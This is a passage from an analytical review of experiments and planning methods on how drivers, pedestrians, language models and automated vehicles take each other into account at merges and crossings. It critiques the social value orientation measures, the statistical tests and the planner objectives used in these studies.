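Shirado and a partly different team then tested whether it matters that the cars are real. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) compared the robot cars with virtual copies. The 120 pairs of participants knew which kind they were driving. The controls, pay and camera views were almost the same for both, and the researchers again varied automatic steering and messages. The table shows the results without automatic steering.

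| Cars | Messages | Turn-taking | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | No | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Real | No | 4.7% | 11.3% |
| Virtual | Yes | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Real | Yes | 24.7% | 10.7% |

The figures for real cars are so close to those from 2023 that some may come from the same sessions. If so, the new evidence is mainly about the virtual cars.

Drivers of virtual cars crashed roughly twice as often as drivers of real ones, which is a reason to be careful with collision rates from simulators such as the one at Delft. Without messages, drivers of real cars took turns less often than drivers of virtual cars and swerved later, which left the other driver less time to notice and respond. With messages, drivers of real cars took turns more often than drivers of virtual cars, and communicated more after one of them had given way.

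The test for this combined effect of realism and messages gave a p-value of 0.017. It used 1,200 rounds from only 120 pairs, and what a pair does in one round depends heavily on the round before. If the test treated the rounds as independent, it made the result look more certain than it is.

Automatic steering again eliminated turn-taking, with real and virtual cars and with or without messages. One participant with automatic steering wrote of trying to earn the largest possible bonus and not being "really concerned about the other driver". Another, who steered a real car manually and ended up alternating, explained, "I am courteous in real life." The researchers chose these comments as illustrations, but they suggest that some people saw the manual game as a social encounter and the assisted one as a task to finish as fast as possible.

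### What the estimated angles mean here

Both papers also calculate SVO angles from driving rather than from a questionnaire. In 2023, Shirado and colleagues measured a driver's reward to self as the distance the driver travelled per second before the cars passed. The reward to the other driver was the distance the other gained while the first driver was off the lane, minus the distance the other lost by leaving the lane for the first driver. The angle comes from the ratio of the two rewards.

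By this measure, drivers were purely self-interested (an angle within 2.5° of zero) in 13.6% of rounds with manual cars and 79.3% of rounds with automatic steering. The paper concludes that the assistance changed the SVO of at least 65.7% of people. But 65.7 is the difference between those two percentages, which count rounds, not people, and the same driver can contribute up to ten rounds.

The researchers' treatment of automatic swerves is a bigger problem. They reasoned that a driver who lets the machine swerve doesn't intend to help the other person, so they counted no reward to the other person. This almost guarantees a social value orientation angle at or near zero. Without messages, drivers left the swerve to the machine 88.3% of the time, and 88.0% of the angles were near zero. With messages, the figures were 71.0% and 70.7%. The angle therefore adds very little information beyond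 how often drivers let the machine steer.

Shirado and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, so they rightly say that differences in character can't explain the result. But this makes it harder to interpret the angle as a person's orientation. The table of thresholds shows that a driver whose orientation stays at 30° would yield in a manual car but go straight with automatic steering at a cost of $0.30.

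A single encounter can also give the wrong impression of a driver who takes turns. The 2025 follow-up notes that such a driver has a positive angle in one round and a negative one in the next. Someone who saw only the first round might call the driver altruistic, or competitive if they saw only the second, but over both rounds the driver has shared the road equally.

### People who decide in advance

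Other experiments seem to show that machines make people more cooperative. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people program their vehicles to cooperate more than they would if they were driving. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch said the team had expected the opposite, since earlier work on people who act through human intermediaries suggested that AI representatives might make them more selfish.

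Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a four-person prisoner's dilemma about air conditioning. Each participant decided ten times, without communicating, whether to turn it on after their car had stopped, which was comfortable for them but bad for the environment. Half decided in the moment, and the half who programmed their decisions in advance were more likely to leave the air conditioning off. These experiments did not test decisions about yielding.

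De Melo and colleagues attribute this to attention. When people program a machine, the immediate selfish reward is less prominent, so they give more weight to everyone's interests. The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma without vehicles. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, programming made a similar difference to people with different social values in the first experiment. Those values may still have influenced how much people cooperated.

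Several other experiments had similar results. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018), participants made fairer decisions through an agent than when dealing with others directly, both in negotiations and in ultimatum games, where one person proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a favourable result too, but notes that findings in this area seem to depend on the strategic situation.

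That caution helps explain the apparent conflict with the robot-car experiment. In the air-conditioning experiment, programming changed when people decided but left the dilemma the same. The machine carried out whatever its owner had chosen, and a selfish choice harmed the others as much as before. In the robot-car experiment, people still decided in the moment, but automatic steering removed most of the penalty for being selfish. A person could easily cooperate more when deciding in advance and less when automatic steering will rescue them at the last moment.

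It's less clear that generous programming would help two drivers who need the same lane. Giving way is useful only if the other driver goes, whereas leaving the air conditioning off is useful however many other people do it. With the payoffs used above, the owners of two manual cars programmed always to yield would earn $1.00 each, less than two selfish drivers would earn with automatic steering. To reach $1.25, the owners would need a rule about whose turn it is.

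On most roads, a rule for taking turns can't depend on remembering the other driver, because the two drivers will probably never meet again. It would have to resemble a local custom in which people return a favour to whoever comes next. Shirado and colleagues mention the "Pittsburgh left", where drivers waiting at a light that has just turned green let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them. An automated vehicle could follow this custom without any regard for others, but its programmer would have to know that the custom existed there.

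The person who rides in an automated vehicle may not be the one who programs it. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies quotes de Melo as expecting governments, manufacturers and users to share decisions about its programming and to have competing interests. People were generous when they set their own machine's rule, but a manufacturer that has to compete on journey times may not program the same generosity into its vehicles.

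No participant in these experiments both programmed a car in advance and knew that it would steer itself to avoid a crash. Researchers could test this combination on the robot-car lane by asking people to set their car's behaviour for all ten rounds, with and without automatic steering. If an automatic swerve costs less than *c*/2, even a generous programmer should choose to go straight, since both drivers then lose less than they would by taking turns. Deciding in advance could help if the cost is between *c*/2 and *c*, where both drivers gain from taking turns but each is tempted not to.

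## When one claims priority and the other yields: 3,456 crossing encounters at Tsinghua

Unlike the pairs on the robot-car lane, who had ten rounds to work out whose turn it was, strangers at a crossing meet only once, perhaps for a few seconds. For *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 such encounters in a simple computer game at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They looked for what the encounters that went well had in common, then wrote their findings into instructions for language models.

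### A crossing played for points

In each encounter, one participant controlled a vehicle and another controlled a pedestrian, on straight paths that crossed at right angles. Neither could steer, but each had one key to speed up and another to slow down. Encounters lasted 6.2 seconds on average. The vehicle's path was twice as long as the pedestrian's, but the vehicle also moved and accelerated twice as fast, so two players who did the same thing would arrive at the same time.

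The 96 participants came in groups of three. In each trial, two played each other while the third played a program, and nobody knew who their partner was. This made it hard to build the reciprocity that some of the robot-car pairs achieved.

Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 were gone. Whoever crossed first gained another 50. After a collision, the vehicle's player scored −100 and the pedestrian's player −150.

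A pair that avoided a collision could therefore score between 50 and 150 points together. Yang and colleagues divided this range into thirds and split each third by who crossed first, which made six categories, and they put collisions in a seventh.

| Category | Combined score | Typical encounter |
|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 | About 117 to 150 | One player held a constant speed while the other accelerated through |
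| C3, C4 | About 83 to 117 | Both accelerated, then one slowed down to yield |
| C5, C6 | 50 to about 83 | Both accelerated and then slowed down before one passed |
| C7 | −250 | Neither yielded, and they collided |

The two players in a top-third pair had changed speed for a combined total of at most two seconds. The first six categories therefore rank encounters by how little the players adjusted, which is a reasonable measure of smoothness but does not show whether either player felt badly treated.

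### Early clarity and a head start

In the smooth encounters, it soon became clear who would go first. To measure this, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on the recorded games. From the last second of movement, it estimated the probabilities of three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty:

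h = −Σ p · log₂(p).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. For example, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give 0.57 bits. Entropy fell quickly in C1 and C2, and around the middle of the encounter in C3 to C6. Before collisions, it stayed high until late in the encounter.

The researchers also added up the entropy over each encounter and set a threshold of 5.27 to separate the smoothest encounters from the rest. This number would mean little outside their game. They had softened the network's probabilities to reduce flicker, so that a prediction of 98% with the rest split evenly counted as only 61%. A slow encounter also accumulates more entropy than a quick one that is just as uncertain at each moment.

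The link between clarity and a good score is partly built in, because players who keep changing speed lose points and also make the outcome harder to predict. But clarity may also improve scores, since a player who can see that the other will wait has no reason to brake. This doesn't require kindness, because an entirely selfish player can make the outcome clear by accelerating early.

The player with an advantage at the start also tended to go first. Yang and colleagues varied starting positions and speeds separately, giving the advantage to the pedestrian, the vehicle or neither. Both affected the outcome moderately, position more than speed (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.25 for position and 0.18 for speed).

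This was true even though the speed advantage was much larger when measured in time. If neither player changed speed, a pedestrian with the better position would reach the crossing point 1.3 seconds before the vehicle, and one with the better speed would reach it 4.2 seconds before. But the vehicle's player could make up the speed difference by pressing a key for a fifth of a second and losing about 3 points, whereas a lead in position took longer to close. In the Delft merges, too, drivers seem to have let the car that was visibly ahead go first.

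Even from an equal start, the vehicle went first more often than the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision, though participants may also have been used to letting cars pass.

### Why two courteous parties can get stuck

Yang and colleagues also calculated each player's social value orientation (SVO) angle throughout the encounter and added the two. In the smoothest encounters, the sum quickly approached 90°. It stayed below 90° before collisions, when both players were claiming priority, and would exceed 90° if both held back.

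The scoring rule shows why opposite preferences can help. Whoever goes first earns 50 points. By the SVO formula, a player at 10° values those points at 49 when earning them and at 9 when the other player earns them, so wants to go first. A player at 80° has the reverse values and would rather let the other go first. The table gives one plausible encounter for each of three pairs, with both players starting level and at the same speed relative to their limits.

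| Angles | Sum | What the players do | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° and 80° | 90° | One accelerates to full speed; the other holds its speed | 133 |
| 20° and 20° | 40° | Both accelerate to full speed and brake to a stop; one then goes | 67 |
| 80° and 80° | 160° | Both stop, start again together and stop again; one then goes | 67 |

The two courteous players do exactly as badly as the two selfish ones. Each keeps offering the other an unwanted turn, as happened at the Iowa crossings where both drivers said they would wait. Their one advantage is that the selfish pair would lose 250 points by braking too late.

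However, two players whose angles add up to 90° may not want different things. If both are at 45°, neither minds who goes first. It helps if one angle is well below 45° and the other well above it.

These angles also can't be the players' usual orientations. Scores on the slider measure tend to cluster near 8° and 35°, so most pairs of strangers would add up to between 16° and 70°. If smooth crossings required a sum of 90°, they would be rare. The players must instead have taken on roles for a few seconds.

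### How much of the angle is speed

The calculation itself suggests an even simpler reading. Yang and colleagues define the two rewards as

own reward = exp(own average speed so far) · exp(own current speed − typical speed),

other's reward = exp(other's average speed so far),

and the angle as arctan(other's reward / own reward). The typical speed is the average across all the recorded games, and the pedestrian's speeds count double to make them comparable with the vehicle's. A player who has been moving fast, and still is, gets a low angle.

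Two angles between 0° and 90° add up to exactly 90° when their tangents multiply to 1. Here the average speeds cancel out of that product, leaving

tan(θ₁) · tan(θ₂) = exp(2 · typical speed − first player's current speed − second player's current speed).

The sum is therefore 90° whenever the two players' current speeds average the typical speed. It is lower when their average is above the typical speed and higher when it is below. Two players who approach level with each other, each at the typical speed, both get 45° and a perfect sum of 90°, although they are about to collide.

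The angles in the example can be converted back to speeds in the same way, and they don't depend on what either player wants for the other. If both players have held a constant speed from the start, a vehicle only 0.6 metres per second faster than typical and a pedestrian 0.3 metres per second slower get 10° and 80° respectively. If the vehicle is 1 metre per second faster than typical and the pedestrian half a metre per second faster, both get 20°.

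The finding that good encounters have complementary orientations thus largely restates the fact that one road user sped up while the other did not. Software can still use the sum of the two orientations as a quick warning that both road users are rushing or both are hesitating, but an automated vehicle (AV) could get the same warning by comparing speeds directly.

### Language models at the crossing

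Yang and colleagues next tested five fairly small, fast language models: GPT-5.4-Mini, Llama-4-Maverick, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each took over from a human player at 6,924 moments in the recorded games and chose target speeds for the next two seconds, while the other player moved as recorded. The outcome-predicting network then estimated the probability of a collision and the probability that the model would go first.

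Given a plain description of the game, none of the models matched people on both measures. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama made collisions more likely without going first more often. Doubao went first more often but made collisions more likely, and GPT avoided collisions by yielding.

A second prompt, with an instruction to predict the other player's intentions before acting, changed little. This was a weak test of reasoning about intentions, because every prompt also limited the reply to a single number, so the models could not write down a prediction. A risk-averse prompt made collisions less likely, but the models then went first less often than people did.

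The norm-informed prompt gave the best balance. It included the entropy, both angles and their sum, with advice on how to respond to them. It also advised a player with a head start to accelerate, and later told vehicles to be more assertive and pedestrians to be more cautious. With this prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower estimated collision risk than people and went first about as often. But the entropy values given to these models came from the same network that was used to evaluate their results.

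The live trials avoided this problem. Language models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt. These networks received only positions, speeds, distances, times and their assigned role. Twenty-four new participants played against them, believing their opponents were people. The table shows approximate average scores, calculated from the paper's percentages and lists of participants' scores.

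| Who played the human participant | Own score | Participant's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with plain prompt | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Agent with intention-inferring prompt | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Agent with risk-averse prompt | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Agent with norm-informed prompt | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Another person | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |

The norm-informed agent's combined score was nearly four times that of the plain agent and 43% higher than that of two people. The first comparison is less impressive because the plain agent played very badly. Just telling the model to fear collisions raised the combined score to 106, and the three regularities added another 12%. Collisions also weigh so heavily in these averages that preventing one collision in every ten encounters could explain the whole difference between the norm-informed agent and a human partner.

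Most of the gain went to the agent's opponents: participants scored about 26 points more against the norm-informed agent than against another person, while the agent itself scored only about 10 points more than a person would.

Yang and colleagues also trained an agent by trial and error, with rewards for following the three regularities. It did about as well as the norm-informed agent, and its partners did better than those of an agent trained mainly on its own score. However, its rewards also included the pair's combined score and put twice as much weight on avoiding collisions, so the three regularities may not explain all of the improvement.

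Other tests suggest that language models can't be relied on to choose well between going and waiting. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tested six older models in text-based encounters that hid the other road user's intention. DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 98% of stand-offs with another car but only 17% of encounters with a pedestrian who might be bluffing. It rarely hit the pedestrian. Most often it braked, crept forward and never got past. In stand-offs with another car, Mistral-Small-3.2 made the right decision 92% of the time but got through safely only 58% of the time.

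Kumar also made the stand-off harder by having the other car first show the opposite of its real intention. Success fell from 90% to 40% for Qwen3-30B and from 90% to 60% for DeepSeek, while Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed close to 100%, apparently because it waited until the other car had committed. An early signal helps only if it is reliable, and the Tsinghua measure of clarity assumes that it is.

A prompt change that helps one model may harm another. When Mohammad and colleagues removed the instruction to choose explicitly between merging first and yielding, OpenAI's o3 began to respond to relative speed as people do, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's collision rate rose from 25% to 38%. The norm-informed prompt helped all five models at Tsinghua to some extent, but only DeepSeek was tested with it against people in real time.

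### From points to people and cars

Players in the Tsinghua game lost only points in a collision, and people may take risks with points that they would not take with a car. The researchers also paid participants between 75 and 150 yuan according to their final rank. This gave players some reason to reduce each other's rewards, although Yang and colleagues say that nobody could benefit from doing so and that negative angles therefore do not arise.

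Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Who goes first?*, ran a more realistic experiment at the University of Leeds. They linked a driving simulator to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a projected street. Each of 32 pairs met 40 times, half the time at zebra crossings, and both people were told to imagine they were late for an important meeting. There were still no collisions in 1,279 recorded encounters. The study also measured SVO properly, by having everyone take the slider measure afterwards.

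The situation predicted who went first, but the difference between the pedestrian's and driver's SVO angles did not (P = 0.74). Each extra second before the car would arrive multiplied the odds of the pedestrian going first by about six, and at zebra crossings every pedestrian went first if the car was at least 5 seconds away. The SVO difference predicted only how long pedestrians hesitated, with a pedestrian 20° more altruistic than the driver taking about a third of a second longer to step out.

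This comes close to the test that the Highway 101 study lacked, but it can't rule out an effect of orientation on who yields. With so few pairs, a 20° difference in orientation could double or halve the odds of yielding. Participants averaged about 53° in both roles, and none were individualists or competitors, so the sample lacked the people most likely to refuse to yield.

There is some reason to trust linked simulators. *Testing the Validity of Multiparticipant Distributed Simulation* compared one with street recordings from the same British city and found similar nonverbal communication between drivers and pedestrians in both. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) used a physical vehicle and found that pedestrians yielded in the pattern predicted by Sequential Chicken, a model that treats the approach as a series of choices between going on and giving way.

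The Tsinghua results are harder to apply to two drivers. A pedestrian has much more to lose in a collision than a driver, and the norm-informed prompt used this difference to help decide who should yield. Two similar cars don't differ in this way. When Yang and colleagues had agents play against copies of themselves, those without the advice about advantage scored consistently lower because nothing gave the copies different roles. Two AVs running the same software would have the same problem if they reached an intersection together, and would need a rule that treats them differently, such as yielding to the car on the right.

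## Three ways to build regard for other drivers into a planner

Yang and colleagues used prompts to tell language models how to take the other road user into account. Most planners for automated vehicles (AVs) have no prompt and pick the movement that scores best on a numerical objective, so designers who want an AV to consider other drivers have to account for them in that objective. A planner from 2016 includes other drivers' reactions but not their losses. One from 2018 penalizes the AV for the losses it causes them. Several later planners give the AV its own social value orientation (SVO) angle.

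The three approaches are easiest to compare on a single merge. Suppose an AV on a ramp is level with a human driver on the highway and can choose among three plans. Each plan's losses are measured in seconds, with discomfort counted as lost time.

| AV's plan | AV loses | Human loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in with a small gap | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Speed up and merge ahead with a larger gap | 1 | 1 | 2 |
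| Wait and merge behind | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The AV can cut in only if the human driver brakes. To use the larger gap, the AV has to accelerate harder, but the human driver only has to ease off a little.

### Predicting that the other driver will brake

Older planners usually predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this makes AVs defensive and hard to read, and that it ignores how people respond to what the AV does. Their planner solves one optimisation inside another:

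human's response: u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H),

AV's plan: u_R\* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H\*(u_R)).

Here u_R and u_H are the steering and acceleration of the AV and the human over the next few moments, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. The planner computes the human's best response to each possible AV plan, then chooses the plan that gives the AV the highest reward given that response. The AV carries out only the first step before planning again.

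In the example merge, a planner that predicts the human will hold their speed would reject both plans for merging ahead and wait, losing 8 seconds. The nested planner predicts that the human will brake, so it cuts in and loses no time. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the AV likewise merges ahead when it anticipates braking and behind when it treats the human as a moving obstacle.

The mathematics shows where the cut-in comes from. To improve a plan, the planner calculates how the AV's reward changes when the plan changes slightly:

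dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) · (∂u_H\*/∂u_R).

The term before the plus sign is the direct effect of the AV's own movement. The product after it is the effect that comes through the human's reaction, which a planner that treats people as moving obstacles leaves out. Since the human's best response is where the slope of R_H is zero, the planner can calculate how that response shifts:

∂u_H\*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

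For example, suppose the AV moves over by an amount *s*, the human brakes by an amount *b*, and the human's reward is −*b*² − (*s* − *b*)². The human dislikes braking, but also dislikes braking less than the AV's movement calls for. The human's best choice is *b* = *s*/2, so each unit the AV moves over produces half a unit of braking. If the braking opens the gap that the AV needs, moving over further keeps improving the plan, and the search ends in a cut-in even though nobody programmed one. The planner uses the human's reward to predict the braking, but gives it no weight when choosing the plan.

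In effect, this gives the AV the first move in a game of chicken. The planner assumes that the human knows what the AV is about to do and won't try to change it. Even a driver with an SVO angle of 0° would then brake, so the planner does not depend on people's goodwill.

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner on ten experienced drivers in a simple top-down simulator. In one scenario, they added to the AV's reward a penalty that grew with the square of the human's speed. The AV pulled in front, and people drove significantly more slowly than they did with an AV rewarded only for its own speed and safety. In another, the AV straddled two lanes to make people move into a third. At an intersection, the researchers rewarded the AV for getting the human to go first. It backed up slightly, and significantly more people went ahead of it. Depending on the reward, the same method can make an AV cut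 in or do something that looks courteous.

The study shows that the planner can produce a reaction its designers specify. It is weaker evidence about an AV that cuts in only to save itself time, a behavior the researchers demonstrated with a simulated driver. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) notes that the 2016 reward explicitly included the human's speed, and that without such a term the method becomes a selfish baseline in a merge. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a longer version of the 2016 study, found that the planner was more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles. The planner also made the AV probe other drivers, for instance by inching into an intersection to see whether it could go through.

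The prediction is the weak point because Sadigh and colleagues learned the human reward from a single driver's demonstrations, and other people may brake later or not at all. If a collision counts as losing 100 seconds, and more than 1% of drivers fail to brake in time for the small gap, cutting in has an expected loss of more than 1 second. Even a selfish AV should then choose the larger gap, if it leaves slow drivers enough time to react. An AV may therefore look courteous just because its designers have a more realistic view of how people drive.

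### When drivers get to know the planner

People may also stop braking once they know what the AV will do. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested a planner of the 2016 type on 45 people who chose their responses online and 10 who drove in a simulator. Each person met the AV on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout, 12 times each. The researchers rewarded the AV for slowing people down.

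At first it succeeded, but by the last encounter the online participants passed the AV significantly more often, and the simulator drivers got significantly further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised without AVs until they reached expert-level scores, so general improvement is unlikely to explain much of the change. In the online study, the roundabout was an exception because people rarely yielded there even at the start. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that these participants may have thought they had right of way.

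In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) followed this by testing three planners with 20 drivers. Each driver met each planner 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One planner was of the 2016 type, and another added random noise to its movements. Both lost much of their influence as people learned to get around them. The third also estimated how each person's strategy was changing in response to the AV, and it was still crossing ahead of people at the end. It had fewer collisions at the intersection than the other two.

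The statistical tests seem to treat 600 encounters from 20 people as if they came from 600 separate people, so the differences are less certain than the p-values suggest. The participants also faced an opponent that tried to slow them down as a goal in itself, which an ordinary AV has no reason to do. People might resist less if the AV were only trying to get a place in the lane. But the problem could easily arise on real roads, because drivers may meet the same software every day in different AVs.

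The solution has a cost of its own. Participants found the third planner harder to predict than the others and felt that they had to change their own driving more. In a companion experiment with a drone that crossed people's paths, the researchers rewarded it directly for keeping people unsure of its aims:

reward = own task reward + λ · (entropy of the person's belief about the drone's aims).

The drone then had to back off less than a drone using the standard planner. At Tsinghua, however, crossings went smoothly when uncertainty about who would go first fell quickly. An AV that stays hard to read may keep its advantage, but other drivers have to watch it more closely and may brake unnecessarily.

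### Charging the AV for the trouble it causes

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, saw that better predictions were making planners more aggressive. One of them, Anca Dragan, had also worked on the 2016 planner. They kept the prediction of the human's response but changed what the AV minimises:

AV's cost = own cost + λ · courtesy cost,

courtesy cost = max(0, human's cost − human's cost in the alternative).

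The number λ sets how much courtesy matters. The "alternative" is an imagined situation in which the human does as well as possible, and Sun and colleagues considered three versions of it:

| Imagined situation | What the AV owes the human |
|---|---|
| The AV is not there | An undisturbed journey |
| The AV does everything it can to help | The best outcome that the AV could arrange |
| The AV keeps doing what it was just doing | No more trouble than it was already causing |

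The AV gets no reward for leaving the human better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They also wanted to avoid penalizing the AV for delays it had not caused, because that might make it too timid.

In the example merge, the human would lose nothing if the AV were absent. The AV's cost is therefore 3λ for cutting in, 1 + λ for merging with the larger gap and 8 for waiting. The AV cuts in if λ is below 0.5, merges with the larger gap if λ is between 0.5 and 7, and waits if λ is above 7.

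Sun and colleagues' simulations at one-tenth scale show the same progression. When both cars started at 0.85 metres per second, the selfish AV merged with a small gap and made the human brake. As λ rose, the AV left more room, until the human could keep a steady speed. When both started at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous AV merged behind the human instead. The courteous AV also waited before turning left, whereas a selfish AV turned immediately and forced an oncoming driver to brake.

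The choice of alternative makes no difference in these cases, but it can matter more than λ. Suppose the roles are reversed, as in the first payoff table, so that the AV is on the highway and loses 3 seconds by yielding, while the merging human loses 8 seconds if the AV goes. If the alternative is a world without the AV, the AV's penalty is 8λ for going and 3 for yielding, so it yields when λ is above 0.375. If the alternative is that the AV carries on as before, the human would lose the 8 seconds anyway, so going has no courtesy penalty and the AV never yields, however large λ is.

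Sun and colleagues found this in a simulation where a human wanted to turn right in front of an AV coming from the left. An AV that compared its behaviour with carrying on went first, while one that used either of the other alternatives slowed down. They suggest that carrying on may be the fairest comparison because an AV's passengers have needs too. But this comparison makes the standard of courtesy depend on what the AV has already done. If an AV has begun to steer into somebody's lane, carrying on means cutting them off, so finishing the cut-in may add little or no penalty, and only the start of the manoeuvre would be properly penalised.

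The most generous alternative has the opposite problem. In one simulation, an AV had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction while a human driver approached from the other direction and a third car waited behind the AV. With a high λ, the AV backed up to block the third car until the oncoming driver had passed. It had been programmed to be courteous only to the oncoming driver, so it gave no weight to the third driver's inconvenience. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be practical on real roads and that it is hard to be courteous to everyone at once.

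Later planners measure courtesy differently. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) compares how the other driver would probably behave with and without the AV, and rewards the AV for keeping the two similar. This protects people's original plans, but it discourages welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers a human driving behind an AV, and penalizes the AV for the squared difference between the human's speed and the speed limit. The penalty is simple to calculate, but it applies even when a queue further ahead is holding up both cars.

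### Whether courtesy explains how people drive

Sun and colleagues also asked whether human drivers behave as if they were minimising a courtesy cost. They took 153 left lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 and used inverse reinforcement learning to fit two models to 100 of them. The selfish model had terms for speed, comfort, reaching the target lane and distance from other cars, and the second model added a courtesy term. They then used each model to plan the remaining 53 lane changes.

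The courteous model's paths were much closer to the ones people drove, and they left more room for the driver behind. Comparing paths this way is a better test than comparing fit on the training recordings because, as Sun and colleagues point out, an extra term nearly always improves that fit.

The improved predictions still don't show that the drivers cared about the person behind them. Someone changing lanes has a selfish reason to leave room, since the driver behind might otherwise hit them. The selfish model had a term for distance from surrounding cars, but it treated a car behind the same as one ahead or alongside. A term for the risk of a rear-end collision might have improved the predictions just as much.

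The fitted weights give another reason for doubt. Relative to the weight on reaching the target lane, adding courtesy reduced the weight on speed by a factor of about 100 and raised the weight on smooth acceleration by a similar factor. The courteous model therefore also describes a driver who is in less of a hurry and dislikes sudden changes. Sun and colleagues credit courtesy with smoother and less aggressive merges, but some of the improvement may come from the changes in the other weights. Setting λ to zero in the fitted courteous model, with the other weights unchanged, would help to separate the two effects.

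Even if designers knew exactly how courteous human drivers are, they would still have to decide how courteous an AV should be. Sun and colleagues warn that copying people's weights produces a model of human drivers, which may not be what an AV should optimise. They suggest that designers might choose a higher λ, particularly for AVs with nobody on board. An empty AV that waits 8 seconds delays no passengers of its own, though it may still delay the cars behind it.

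### Giving the AV an angle of its own

Designers can also put other people into the objective by applying the SVO formula to the AV itself. They choose the AV's angle φ, and the AV counts a second of somebody else's time as tan(φ) seconds of its own. In the example merge, tan(φ) takes the place of λ, so the thresholds of 0.5 and 7 become angles of about 27° and 82°.

| Planner | Cuts in | Takes the larger gap | Waits |
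|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the response, own reward only | Always | Never | Never |
| Courtesy cost, compared with no AV | λ below 0.5 | λ from 0.5 to 7 | λ above 7 |
| SVO reward | φ below 27° | φ from 27° to 82° | φ above 82° |

The courtesy and SVO planners agree here because the human would lose nothing if the AV weren't there. They differ when the AV can make somebody better off than they would otherwise have been, which only the SVO planner rewards. In the reversed merge, an AV with an SVO angle above 21° yields even if it had been about to go first, because the SVO formula doesn't compare the outcome with any alternative.

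The example also shows why an intermediate angle may be best overall. Choosing the larger gap delays the two cars by 2 seconds in total, compared with 3 for cutting in and 8 for waiting. An AV with an angle close to 90° would be so altruistic that it would waste time overall, giving up 8 seconds to save the human 1 second.

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, looked for the best angle in a simulated merge. A car on a ramp had to join a highway that carried both AVs and simulated human drivers. The AVs learned by trial and error over 15,000 simulated episodes, and the researchers tested them on 2,000 new ones. They could share what they saw but not what they planned to do. Each AV's reward was

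cos(φ) · own reward + sin(φ) · [sin(θ) · other AVs' rewards + cos(θ) · human drivers' rewards].

The second angle, θ, sets how the AV divides its regard between human drivers and other AVs. At 90° the AV considers only other AVs, and at 45° it gives both groups equal weight.

When the merging car had a human driver, most merges failed if the AVs were selfish or considered only each other. When the AVs considered human drivers as well as each other, 12.2% of merges failed. Typically, one AV slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap, while the AVs ahead sped up. On average, both AVs and human drivers travelled further than they did with selfish AVs, so slowing down to let the car merge did not hold up traffic overall.

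Toghi and colleagues then trained AVs with different angles and scored each angle by giving equal weight to crashes and failed merges. The best angle was between 0° and 90°. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the SVO formula and also reports a best angle between the two. The best angle probably depends on the road and the traffic. In the example merge, different delays would move both thresholds.

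The improvement may be due mostly to one bonus rather than to altruism in general. The AVs received this bonus when the merging car got in, and Toghi and colleagues say it was about ten times as influential as the other parts of the reward. It was one of the social terms, so selfish AVs did not receive it. The comparison is therefore largely between AVs trained to get the car in and AVs trained without that goal. A more general regard for other drivers' speed might have achieved much less.

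### How the simulated people drove

The gains also depend on what the simulated human drivers could do. Toghi and colleagues simulated them with two standard traffic models. One of these, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration from its own speed, its preferred speed, and the distance and speed of the car ahead. It doesn't account for cars on a ramp, so a simulated driver wouldn't slow down for the merging car until it was in front of them.

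The other model, MOBIL, decides when to change lanes. A driver changes lanes if it is safe and if

own gain in acceleration + sin(φ) · the followers' gain > 0.2 m/s²,

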